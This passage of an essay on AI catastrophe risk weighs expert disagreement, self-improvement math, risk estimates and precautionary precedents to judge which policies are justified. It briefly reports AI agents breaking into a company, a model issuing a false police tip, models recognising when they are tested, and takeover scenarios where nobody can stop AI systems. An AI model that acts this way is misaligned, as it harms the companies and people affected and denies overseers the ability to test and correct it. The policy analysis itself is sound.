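Their best argument is that hospitals, courts and offices have to adopt a capability before it changes much. This applies well to benefits and job losses, but less well to unintended harm, because an AI agent can break into a company without being adopted there first, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. AI research may also have fewer such bottlenecks than medicine, since a new training method needs no clinical trial.

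Kapoor and colleagues accept that self-improvement is worth watching. They say most tests of it use tasks with easily checked answers, and they see a growing gap between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. In their first test, frontier agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. Because the results can go out of date in months, they plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models.

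### Doubts about runaway self-improvement

Ramez Naam, a technology writer and novelist who forecast the fall in the price of solar power, accepts that AI already helps to improve itself. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) calculates that this feedback would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away.

In the simplest version of such a loop, each improvement in AI speeds up research and so produces a further improvement. Suppose a 1 percent improvement leads to another of 0.2 percent, then 0.04, then 0.008. The total never passes 1.25 percent. If the 1 percent improvement leads to only 0.1 percent more, and later gains shrink at the same rate, the total is about 1.11 percent. For the loop to continue without outside help, each improvement must produce another at least as large, which requires feedback 5 times stronger in the first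 case and 10 times stronger in the second. Until then, progress needs a steady supply of extra money, chips and people, and Naam argues that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more of them.

He wrote in September that he saw no signs of runaway acceleration. The strongest evidence against this view is METR's November estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. According to Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI, "with substantial uncertainty." Salvaggio is wary of the result because Anthropic commissioned the assessment and METR has close ties to the industry.

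Even if the estimate is right, one doubling does not show that the loop can sustain itself. invertedpassion (2026) believes that a crude form of self-improvement has begun, but suggests in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* that the biggest reason for faster releases may be a $10 billion industry that sells simulated work tasks for training models. If so, some of the speedup comes from spending on these tasks, which fits Naam's account rather well.

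Smith thinks the dispute may have little practical importance, because AI in 2040 will look "godlike" with or without an intelligence explosion. But the risk of unintended harm depends heavily on whether people have fourteen years or a few months to correct faults.

LeCun's doubts concern the design of today's models. He has put the chance of catastrophe below 0.01 percent, and he has left Meta to work on the more controllable systems he expects to replace language models. His low estimate depends on his forecast that language models, which he has called unsafe, will never reach human level. If companies reach human-level AI by extending the present designs, his own reasoning would be cause for worry. His case for low risk would then depend mostly on his reply to Russell in their 2019 exchange, that designers can always correct a bad objective.

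### Present harms and company power

In 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell objected that talk of superintelligence distracts from present harm. In 2024, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres urged researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which engineers can write safety tests, instead of a machine that is supposed to do everything. Mitchell co-wrote *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), which cites researchers who dispute the motives behind claims about AGI, the scientific standing of those claims, and even what "intelligence" and "generality" mean.

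Their strongest point is about testing. A bridge engineer knows what load to test for, but nobody can list every situation a general-purpose agent will meet. The false tip in Philadelphia came from a model with an almost unlimited assignment.

The incidents of 2026 have made it harder to separate present harm from future danger. When AI agents break into a real company, the break-in is a present harm for which an AI company is responsible, and it is also what Hinton and Bengio are warning about. Bengio and Gebru could both want OpenAI to answer for it and still disagree about whether it is an early sign of something much worse.

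### Those who fear slowing down

David Sacks, the adviser to President Trump who called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture," wrote in August 2025 that the "doomer" story had been wrong. He said it predicted that one model would improve itself and leave the others behind, but the leading models were closely matched and competing hard. He was right about the models, and his argument resembles Robin Hanson's case against Yudkowsky in 2008. But it addresses only the fear of a single dominant machine. Several companies can each lose control of an agent even if none pulls ahead, and close competition gives each of them less time for testing.

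The investor Marc Andreessen, who co-founded Netscape, argued in a 2023 manifesto that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and he likened those deaths to murder. He estimates the risk of catastrophe at zero. If that were true, any delay to a useful medicine would be a pure loss, but with even a small chance of extinction, delay also has a benefit that has to be weighed against the loss. His argument also proves little about which work to slow, since a limit on self-improving AI need not stop a hospital from using existing models.

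Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI runs on, complained in September 2026 that predictions of doom "are hurtful" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). He has also attacked Hinton's record as a forecaster. Hinton is open to that criticism because he said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, predicting that AI would surpass them within five years. Hospitals still employ radiologists, which is a good reason to doubt his dates, though AI has also at times advanced faster than he and other experts expected. Huang has a financial interest in the debate, because a slowdown would reduce demand for chips.

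### Why the published estimates cannot be ranked

Widely circulated lists of extinction risk estimates place Yudkowsky near the top and LeCun near the bottom. Their relative order is reliable enough, but the order of most people in between means very little because they were answering different questions.

Some estimates of the chance of disaster depend on a condition. Geoffrey Irving, the safety researcher, gave 50 percent in October 2026, assuming that somebody creates superintelligence. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave more than 10 percent for the next decade, without that assumption. Their views may be closer than these figures suggest. If Irving thought there was a 20 percent chance of superintelligence within the decade, and that any disaster would follow promptly, his estimate for the decade would be 10 percent.

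The time span can change a number just as much. If the risk were a steady 10 percent per decade, the chance of disaster by 2100 would be about 54 percent. Two people with those estimates might agree completely, and one would appear on the list as a moderate and the other as an alarmist. (The real risk is unlikely to be steady, which makes converting such figures harder still.)

Forecasts also differ in the outcomes they describe. In 2023 Paul Christiano, now on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave a 20 percent chance that most people die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and a 46 percent chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future in that period. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years." By this he meant that AI systems would be in charge and that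 nobody, including the American president, could stop them. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but a takeover in his sense could happen without killing anyone.

In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) mocks the phrase in his title by asking what outcomes are similarly bad to extinction. He proposes the usual breakdown of risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability, multiplied together, which a single percentage does not show separately. Better computer security, for example, would reduce vulnerability without making any AI system less dangerous.

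Bengio's 20 percent includes deliberate harm by people using AI as well as unintended harm. He based it partly on a 50 percent chance of human-level AI within a decade and a better than even chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn against humanity on a large scale. Hinton's own estimate in 2024 was above 50 percent, but he lowered it to 10 to 20 percent after allowing for the opinions of others. Yudkowsky and Soares quote the higher figure, and someone who wanted to reassure an audience could quote the lower one just as accurately.

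Yudkowsky and Soares dislike these numbers for another reason. One person may give a high estimate because she thinks the world cannot prevent a catastrophe, and another because he thinks it can but won't. A government needs to know which they mean. Separate estimates, such as an 80 percent risk if nobody acts and 10 percent if governments do, are more useful to a minister than a single combined figure, which would mostly reflect a guess about whether governments will act.

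### Similar estimates, different policies

Bengio's estimate of 20 percent is close to Amodei's 25 percent, even allowing for the different outcomes they are estimating. But Bengio signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause and now wants treaties, while Amodei runs a frontier lab and calls a pause undesirable. They differ largely because they expect different things to happen if the careful developers stop, and because they are not equally confident that somebody can solve alignment along the way. Musk's estimate of 10 to 20 percent matches Hinton's lower figure, but Musk builds the technology that Hinton wants a global body to contain.

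People with opposite views of the danger can also support similar policies. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone and Gebru thinks the idea is a distraction, but neither wants companies to try to build AGI. Agreement on testing is broader. Naam asks for better data on self-improvement because he could be wrong about it, and Kapoor and his colleagues want early warnings. Hinton wants government evaluators to examine the models before it is too late, and Amodei has offered to give them access.

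## Whether disagreement among experts justifies policy attention

Expert estimates of the risk run from almost zero to near certainty, and the experts may never agree. Many people who want governments to act say that governments don't need to wait for agreement. Their argument has four steps:

1. Some well-informed people see a real chance that AI will cause a catastrophe nobody intended.
2. The harm would be vast, or impossible to undo.
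3. Some measures against it would cost little by comparison.
4. Those measures therefore deserve attention now, while the experts still disagree.

Huw Price, a philosopher who co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency room doctors examine many people whose chest pains turn out to be harmless, because sending home one person with a heart attack is so much worse. Criminal courts, by contrast, require strong evidence before convicting, because the mistake they most want to avoid is convicting an innocent person.

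Disagreement among experts matters because it means a government cannot simply rely on the lowest estimate. It is not itself a sign of danger, and the case for action would be stronger than it is now if every expert put the risk at 5 percent.

Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. NASA's managers said they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the risk was about one in 100. An outsider who thought the managers were nine times as likely to be right as the engineers should still have put the risk at about one in 1,000, a hundred times the managers' figure. The shuttle flew 135 missions, and the crew died on two of them.

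### Who deserves a hearing

This method works only if the people giving the high estimate have relevant expertise. Otherwise anyone could change a government's policy by giving a high one.

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to choose between experts who contradict each other: the arguments each side gives, how many other experts agree with each side, what third parties think of the experts' competence, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

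A layperson usually can't check the technical parts of an argument, but she can notice who answers objections and who ignores them. Goldman warns that a quick and polished speaker may only be well coached. This test settles little in the AI dispute. When Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun argued on Facebook in 2019, each answered most of the other's points.

The number of experts who hold a view can also mislead, because their opinions may not be independent. Goldman points out that if a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, a thousand of them add nothing to his word. Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that dependent opinions can still count as evidence. A student who would notice if her teacher started talking nonsense adds some weight by agreeing with him. Both points apply to the leaders of AI safety organizations, who have read many of the same books, and to the superforecasters,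 who talk to each other a lot.

Credentials don't separate the two sides, because Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared a Turing Award. Experts on both sides also have interests that could bias them. Track records don't separate them either. Hinton was wrong about radiologists, Andrew Ng was wrong about unlabelled data, and superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the mathematical olympiad, which it then did.

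So Goldman's tests don't show which side to trust. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* casts doubt on whether a novice can reliably reach a better-justified opinion by judging the experts rather than the question. That problem is serious for a patient choosing between two surgeons but less so here, because the first step of the argument only requires that the worried side include competent people with reasons for their view. Hinton and Bengio easily meet that requirement, unlike somebody who predicts an alien landing.

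### What a committee leaves out

Governments tend to hear from experts through committees, which favor consensus. In *Masking Disagreement among Experts*, Beatty (2006) studied a group of scientists who had to decide the maximum acceptable dose of radiation. He found that concerns about credibility and authority affected how they balanced reaching consensus against accurately reporting how much they disagreed.

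Overcoming Bias' *Masking Expert Disagreement* quotes two of the motives Beatty considers for hiding disagreement. Experts may think the public is better off hearing one voice, as children supposedly are when their parents agree. They may also fear that arguing in public will make people doubt their competence, especially if they lack a good track record. Nobody has a track record on superintelligence, so a committee on AI would feel this pressure strongly.

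Suppose eight members of a ten-person panel put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 percent and two put it at 20 percent. The panel might well report that "the risk is low," because most of its members think so. But the average of their estimates is about 4 percent, and a minister who reads the report won't know that two members disagreed and that she should question them.

The night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, argued for hours that the rubber seals might fail in the cold. Their managers at first recommended a delay. NASA officials objected, one saying he was "appalled," and the managers then overruled the engineers and told NASA to go ahead. The commission that investigated the accident found that the people who made the final decision had not heard that Thiokol had first recommended a delay.

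A government should ask its advisers for the range of their opinions, the reasons for the opinions at each end, and how many advisers hold each view.

### How sure is the sceptic?

A sceptic who accepts all this may still think the risk is tiny after looking at the arguments, but her estimate should allow for the chance that she is mistaken.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the risk *if the argument behind it is sound*. They write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound:

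P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The overall risk is an average of the risk if the argument holds and the risk if it fails, weighted by how likely each case is.

A sceptic might have an argument that puts the risk from AI at 0.01 percent, and be 90 percent sure that the argument is right. If it were wrong, she would put the risk at 5 percent, about the median in the AI Impacts surveys. Her overall estimate should then be 0.9 × 0.01 percent plus 0.1 × 5 percent, or about 0.5 percent. That is roughly fifty times the figure she started with, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that her argument is wrong.

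The result depends heavily on two numbers that she has to guess:

| How sure she is of her argument | Risk if it fails | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 5% | 0.06% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 0.06% |
| 50% | 5% | 2.5% |

The 90 percent figure may be too harsh, but even a careful sceptic would struggle to justify 99 percent. Ord and colleagues cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found flaws in about 11 percent of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying errors. Many of those flaws were presumably harmless, but arguments about machines that don't exist yet are much harder to check than statistics.

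She can do better by finding a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If she is 90 percent sure of each, the chance that both fail is 1 percent, and her estimate falls to about 0.06 percent. Physicists did this when people worried that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one physicist spoke of a probability below 10<sup>-40</sup>, far smaller than the chance of a mistake in his reasoning. Physicists also argued separately that cosmic rays have struck the Earth with greater energy for billions of years without destroying it.

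The AI sceptics also have several arguments, but these are not fully independent. LeCun expects progress to be gradual and designers to correct bad objectives in time. Very fast progress would undermine both arguments.

The formula also applies to people who are nearly certain of disaster. Someone whose argument implies a 95 percent risk, who is 90 percent sure of that argument and would otherwise estimate 5 percent, should give an overall estimate of 86 percent. An estimate that already allows for the chance of being wrong needs no further adjustment, and this may be true of a superforecaster's 0.38 percent.

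### Matching the harm to the probability

Few sceptics would deny that extinction is irreversible and the worst outcome imaginable, so the second step of the argument seems safe. But it is easy to misuse by combining the probability of one event with the harm of another.

Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's studies gave a median probability of 62 percent to an AI disaster that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, but 3 percent to extinction. A campaigner who cited 62 percent as the risk of extinction would exaggerate that risk about twentyfold.

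The argument also doesn't cover reversible harm, such as false police tips and biased software, which people can fix as it appears.

### What a small reduction in risk is worth

Governments already have a method of comparing the cost of a safety measure with the lives it might save. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, and *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses the same figure. The agencies base it on what people will pay to avoid small risks, or how much extra pay they want for dangerous jobs. If a typical worker wants an extra $1,000 a year to accept a one-in-10,000 chance of being killed that year, 10,000 such workers together get $10 million for one expected death.

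The same method works for AI:

1. About 340 million people live in the United States. At $10 million each, their lives are worth $3.4 quadrillion.
2. A 1 percent risk of losing them all is equivalent to a loss of $34 trillion.
3. A measure that removed a hundredth of that risk, cutting it from 1 percent to 0.99, would be worth $340 billion.

Somebody who put the risk at 0.01 percent would value the same measure at $3.4 billion, which is a hundred times less but still more than twenty times the £100 million that Britain committed to its AI safety taskforce in 2023. The strongest point in the argument's favour is therefore that the sceptic and the worried person should both be willing to pay for a cheap measure that works.

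The value of a life is the most certain of these inputs, although the US Department of Transportation's range runs from about $7 million to $16.5 million. The size of the risk is a guess, and the share of it that a measure would remove is even less certain, since nobody has observed a measure preventing an AI catastrophe.

Shulman and Thornley face the same difficulty in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. They propose a ten-year American programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion, of which AI safety and governance might take up to $10 billion. They claim it would reduce the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. To support this, they ask the reader to imagine a huge number of possible versions of our world and judge whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe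 in at least one in 1,000 of them. It may well do so, but that judgement is still an intuition.

Jones shows how much depends on such guesses. His central case assumes a 1 percent risk over about a decade, which spending could halve. In that case, he finds that the United States should spend 15.8 percent of its national income each year on reducing the risk. He also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of national income, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. It is zero, for instance, if the risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, or if the spending is a fifth as effective. Jones assumes that reducing the risk is expensive, however, so a cheap measure that worked could be worth funding even in those cases.

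### What delay would cost

The calculation so far leaves out the benefits people would lose if a measure slowed AI. By Jones's figures, Americans produce about $29 trillion a year. A measure that delayed AI products worth 1 percent of that by a year would cost about $290 billion. If it also delayed medicines that would have saved 10,000 American lives that year, it would cost another $100 billion.

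Together these costs exceed the $340 billion that the measure was worth to someone who put the risk at 1 percent. They would be over a hundred times the benefit for someone who put it at 0.01 percent.

In an earlier study, Jones found that if AI helps people live longer, it can be worth accepting quite large risks to get it. *'The AI Dilemma'*, an extension of that study for non-economists, shows that the case for accepting those risks is weaker if the economy would also grow without advanced AI, because people could then get richer without the risk, though more slowly.

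These losses vary widely between measures. Government funding for safety research delays nothing, while a general halt might delay nearly everything. The third step of the argument therefore holds for only some measures, and a government cannot tell which ones from a general statement about AI risk.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that there are only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. One is past experience, such as the accident records that car insurers use, but no past event resembles extinction from AI. Another is a reliable theory, like the one astronomers use for asteroids, but nobody has one for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers."

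A good track record doesn't show that a forecaster's very low probabilities are accurate. In one thought experiment, two forecasters are perfect, except that one never gives a probability below 1 percent. By one standard scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that the other was better. So even the superforecasters' low figures could be far too high without anybody being able to tell.

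They also argue that, to be legitimate, a democratic government has to justify its restrictions to the people it restricts, and that it can't do so with a number that reasonable people are free to reject.

Price replies that governments often have to choose with rough and contested probabilities, and that doing nothing is one of the choices. He is right, but this doesn't fully answer the objection, since a government can still refuse to base drastic action on a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that would be useful even if the risk were negligible, but they reject restricting AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A reader commenting below their essay reasonably asked how they could be confident that restrictions would increase the risk if nobody can estimate these risks.

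Price puts the burden of proof on people who dismiss the risk, while Narayanan and Kapoor put it on people who want to restrict others. These positions are compatible because they concern different decisions. A government should need a very good argument either to stop looking for a danger or to forbid something.

### Would a tiny risk justify anything?

If vast harm makes tiny probabilities important, somebody could justify almost any policy by describing a big enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging." A stranger demands your wallet and threatens to use magic to kill a trillion people if you refuse. You don't believe him, but a trillion lives multiplied by even a minute probability seems to be worth more than a wallet.

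Price answers that the probabilities claimed for AI are "very far from tiny." That is true of the published estimates, but his answer relies on numbers that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. He also sets an extremely demanding standard, suggesting as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights. Even LeCun's ceiling of 0.01 percent is a thousand times higher. Practically every published estimate exceeds Price's limit, which can show that the subject deserves attention but can't help a government choose between policies.

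Shulman and Thornley have a better answer, which is to count only people alive today. Some philosophers also count the enormous number of people who might live in the future, which makes almost any sacrifice today seem worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley think that no democracy would accept a policy based on that reasoning, and that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if they count only the living.

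The method limits the size of the harm, so it avoids Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability is offset by an arbitrarily large claimed harm. If all 340 million Americans faced a one-in-a-billion risk, reducing it by 1% would be worth $34,000.

### Precaution on both sides

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that the precautionary principle, taken strictly, forbids everything. Approving and rejecting a new technology both carry some risk, so someone who must avoid every uncertain danger can't do either. Applied strictly to AI, the principle would require stopping development because AI might escape control, and also continuing it because AI might cure cancer.

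The milder version from environmental law, which only rules out uncertainty as an excuse for delay, avoids this problem. But it doesn't determine which measures to take, so a government still needs to compare their costs and benefits. Sunstein himself accepted a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can calculate, as long as governments consider what the precautions cost.

Precautions can also do direct harm. In the 1970s, scientists found that nitrites, which manufacturers use to preserve meat, could form substances that cause cancer. A ban would have removed the main protection against botulism, a rare but often fatal kind of food poisoning. American regulators instead lowered the permitted amount of nitrites and required an additive that blocks the reaction. Hansen and Tickner report in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that within a year after a monitoring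 programme began, nearly all bacon had no measurable amounts of the cancer-causing substances.

Some precautions against AI could backfire. A requirement to publish all security failures, for example, could help attackers repeat them. In the cost test, a measure that increased a 1 percent risk by a hundredth would do $340 billion of harm. Disagreement about how dangerous AI is doesn't show whether a particular measure would make it safer, so that judgment needs other evidence.

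### When biologists stopped their own experiments

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared, for example, that an experiment might make a common gut bacterium resistant to antibiotics and that the bacterium might then escape the laboratory. They acknowledged that they had very little data and that the delay would hold up worthwhile research.

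Scientists observed the pause, and in February 1975 biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to replace it with safety rules that were stricter for experiments that seemed more dangerous. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them in the late 1970s, as experiments continued without harm. By the early 1980s most of the work needed few special precautions. James Watson, who had signed the letter, came to think the alarm had been a mistake.

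Even if Watson was right that the pause was a mistake, it did little harm. The full pause lasted about seven months, covered only some experiments, and ended when the scientists had a better replacement. But most of the work took place in universities that depended on public money, so the authorities could enforce the later rules by withholding grants. Frontier AI companies don't depend on grants, and they lose customers if they wait.

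### Ozone

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed this. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured a clear loss of ozone.

British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, scientists were still arguing about what had caused the hole, and the measurements that largely settled the question became public afterwards. The first version only required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Governments tightened it as the evidence improved.

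A presentation from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (CHE, 2013) cites a United Nations estimate that the action taken since 1987 prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. Nobody can observe prevented cases, so these figures come from models, but the benefit was clearly large.

The response to ozone depletion is a strong precedent for acting before certainty, but not for acting on expert disagreement alone. By 1987 governments had a well-understood chemical theory and a hole in the ozone layer they could measure, and they were dealing with a small number of manufacturers who could develop substitutes. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI would escape control, or a safer substitute for AI that does the same work.

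### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner, in a study for the European Environment Agency, tested the criticism that precaution leads governments to regulate dangers that don't exist. They examined 88 cases described as false alarms and found only four in which a government had acted and scientists were later highly confident that the suspected danger did not exist. About a third turned out to be real risks. In another third the evidence was still uncertain, and most of the rest involved no regulation, a different risk from the one in dispute, or a choice between two risks.

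One of the four was the American swine flu campaign of 1976. Twelve soldiers in New Jersey fell ill, one fatally, with a virus like the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The feared epidemic never came. Officials stopped the campaign after reports of a rare nerve disease among the roughly 40 million people vaccinated. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of the disease, six of them fatal.

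Early on, one adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. The committee never properly discussed this. Some officials thought distributing the vaccine would then take too long, and they may have been right. But the proposal was an attempt to prepare for a danger without yet accepting the full risk of acting on it, and AI policy has similar options.

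Hansen and Tickner found four false alarms among 88 cases and conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their figure doesn't measure how often precaution is mistaken, because they collected only cases that somebody had already called false alarms, most of them from a few books by critics. They also counted a case as false only if there was strong evidence of safety, which is often impossible to get. If half of the uncertain cases were harmless, there would be about 19 false alarms instead of four.

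All historical evidence of this kind overrepresents warnings that proved correct. Of the 34 case studies in the European Environment Agency's collection, only five describe precautions that people took, because the editors were mostly looking for warnings that had been wrongly ignored. Ozone is famous because the warning was correct, and nobody keeps a list of ignored warnings that came to nothing. History can therefore show that precaution sometimes works, and how it can fail, but not how often an early warning is right.

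### From research to a halt

Disagreement most strongly supports research and monitoring, because research is most valuable when nobody knows who is right. Suppose a government is considering a measure that costs $100 billion and removes a hundredth of the risk, and it thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.01 percent. The average benefit is about $172 billion, so the expected gain from going ahead is $72 billion. If the government could first learn from research which figure was right, it would spend the money only when the risk was 1 percent, and its expected gain would be $120 billion.

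The answer would therefore be worth about $48 billion, though it would be worth nothing if everyone already agreed on 1 percent. Research is unlikely to give such a clear answer, since the best question that the sceptics and worried participants found in 2023 would have narrowed the gap between them only slightly. But even a one-in-ten chance of a clear answer would be worth almost $5 billion.

Disagreement among experts is also enough to justify disclosure requirements. They cost companies little, governments can repeal them, and they meet Narayanan and Kapoor's test because they would be useful even if the chance of catastrophe were zero. Companies may need to report some security flaws to the authorities in confidence.

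Expert disagreement partly justifies mandatory testing. Some of the disagreement exists because only the companies that develop the most capable models can examine them, so giving qualified outsiders access is one way to resolve it. But disagreement doesn't show that the tests work, and models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. Before a government makes a model's release depend on a test score, or extends the testing requirement to small developers, it needs evidence that the tests predict how models behave in use.

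Whether disagreement justifies blocking or delaying a model depends on which experts are right. If holding back a model for 90 days delayed benefits worth 1 percent of national income, it would cost about $72 billion. That is a good price to someone who thinks the risk is 1 percent and that the delay would remove a hundredth of it, but far too much to someone who thinks the risk is 0.01 percent. Before blocking or delaying a model, an agency should have evidence about that model, such as signs that it resists correction or that its developer has hidden test results. Disagreement can still justify creating the power in advance, because passing a law may take longer than an emergency allows.

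A general halt would need much stronger justification than disagreement among experts. Its supporters would have to show that the risk is high, that it would fall during the halt, and that inspectors could catch anyone who carried on in secret. A government that isn't convinced of this can still pay for research into the inspection tools that AI company staff asked for in July 2026. The research would take years, and without it a halt would not be feasible even if the evidence for one became overwhelming.
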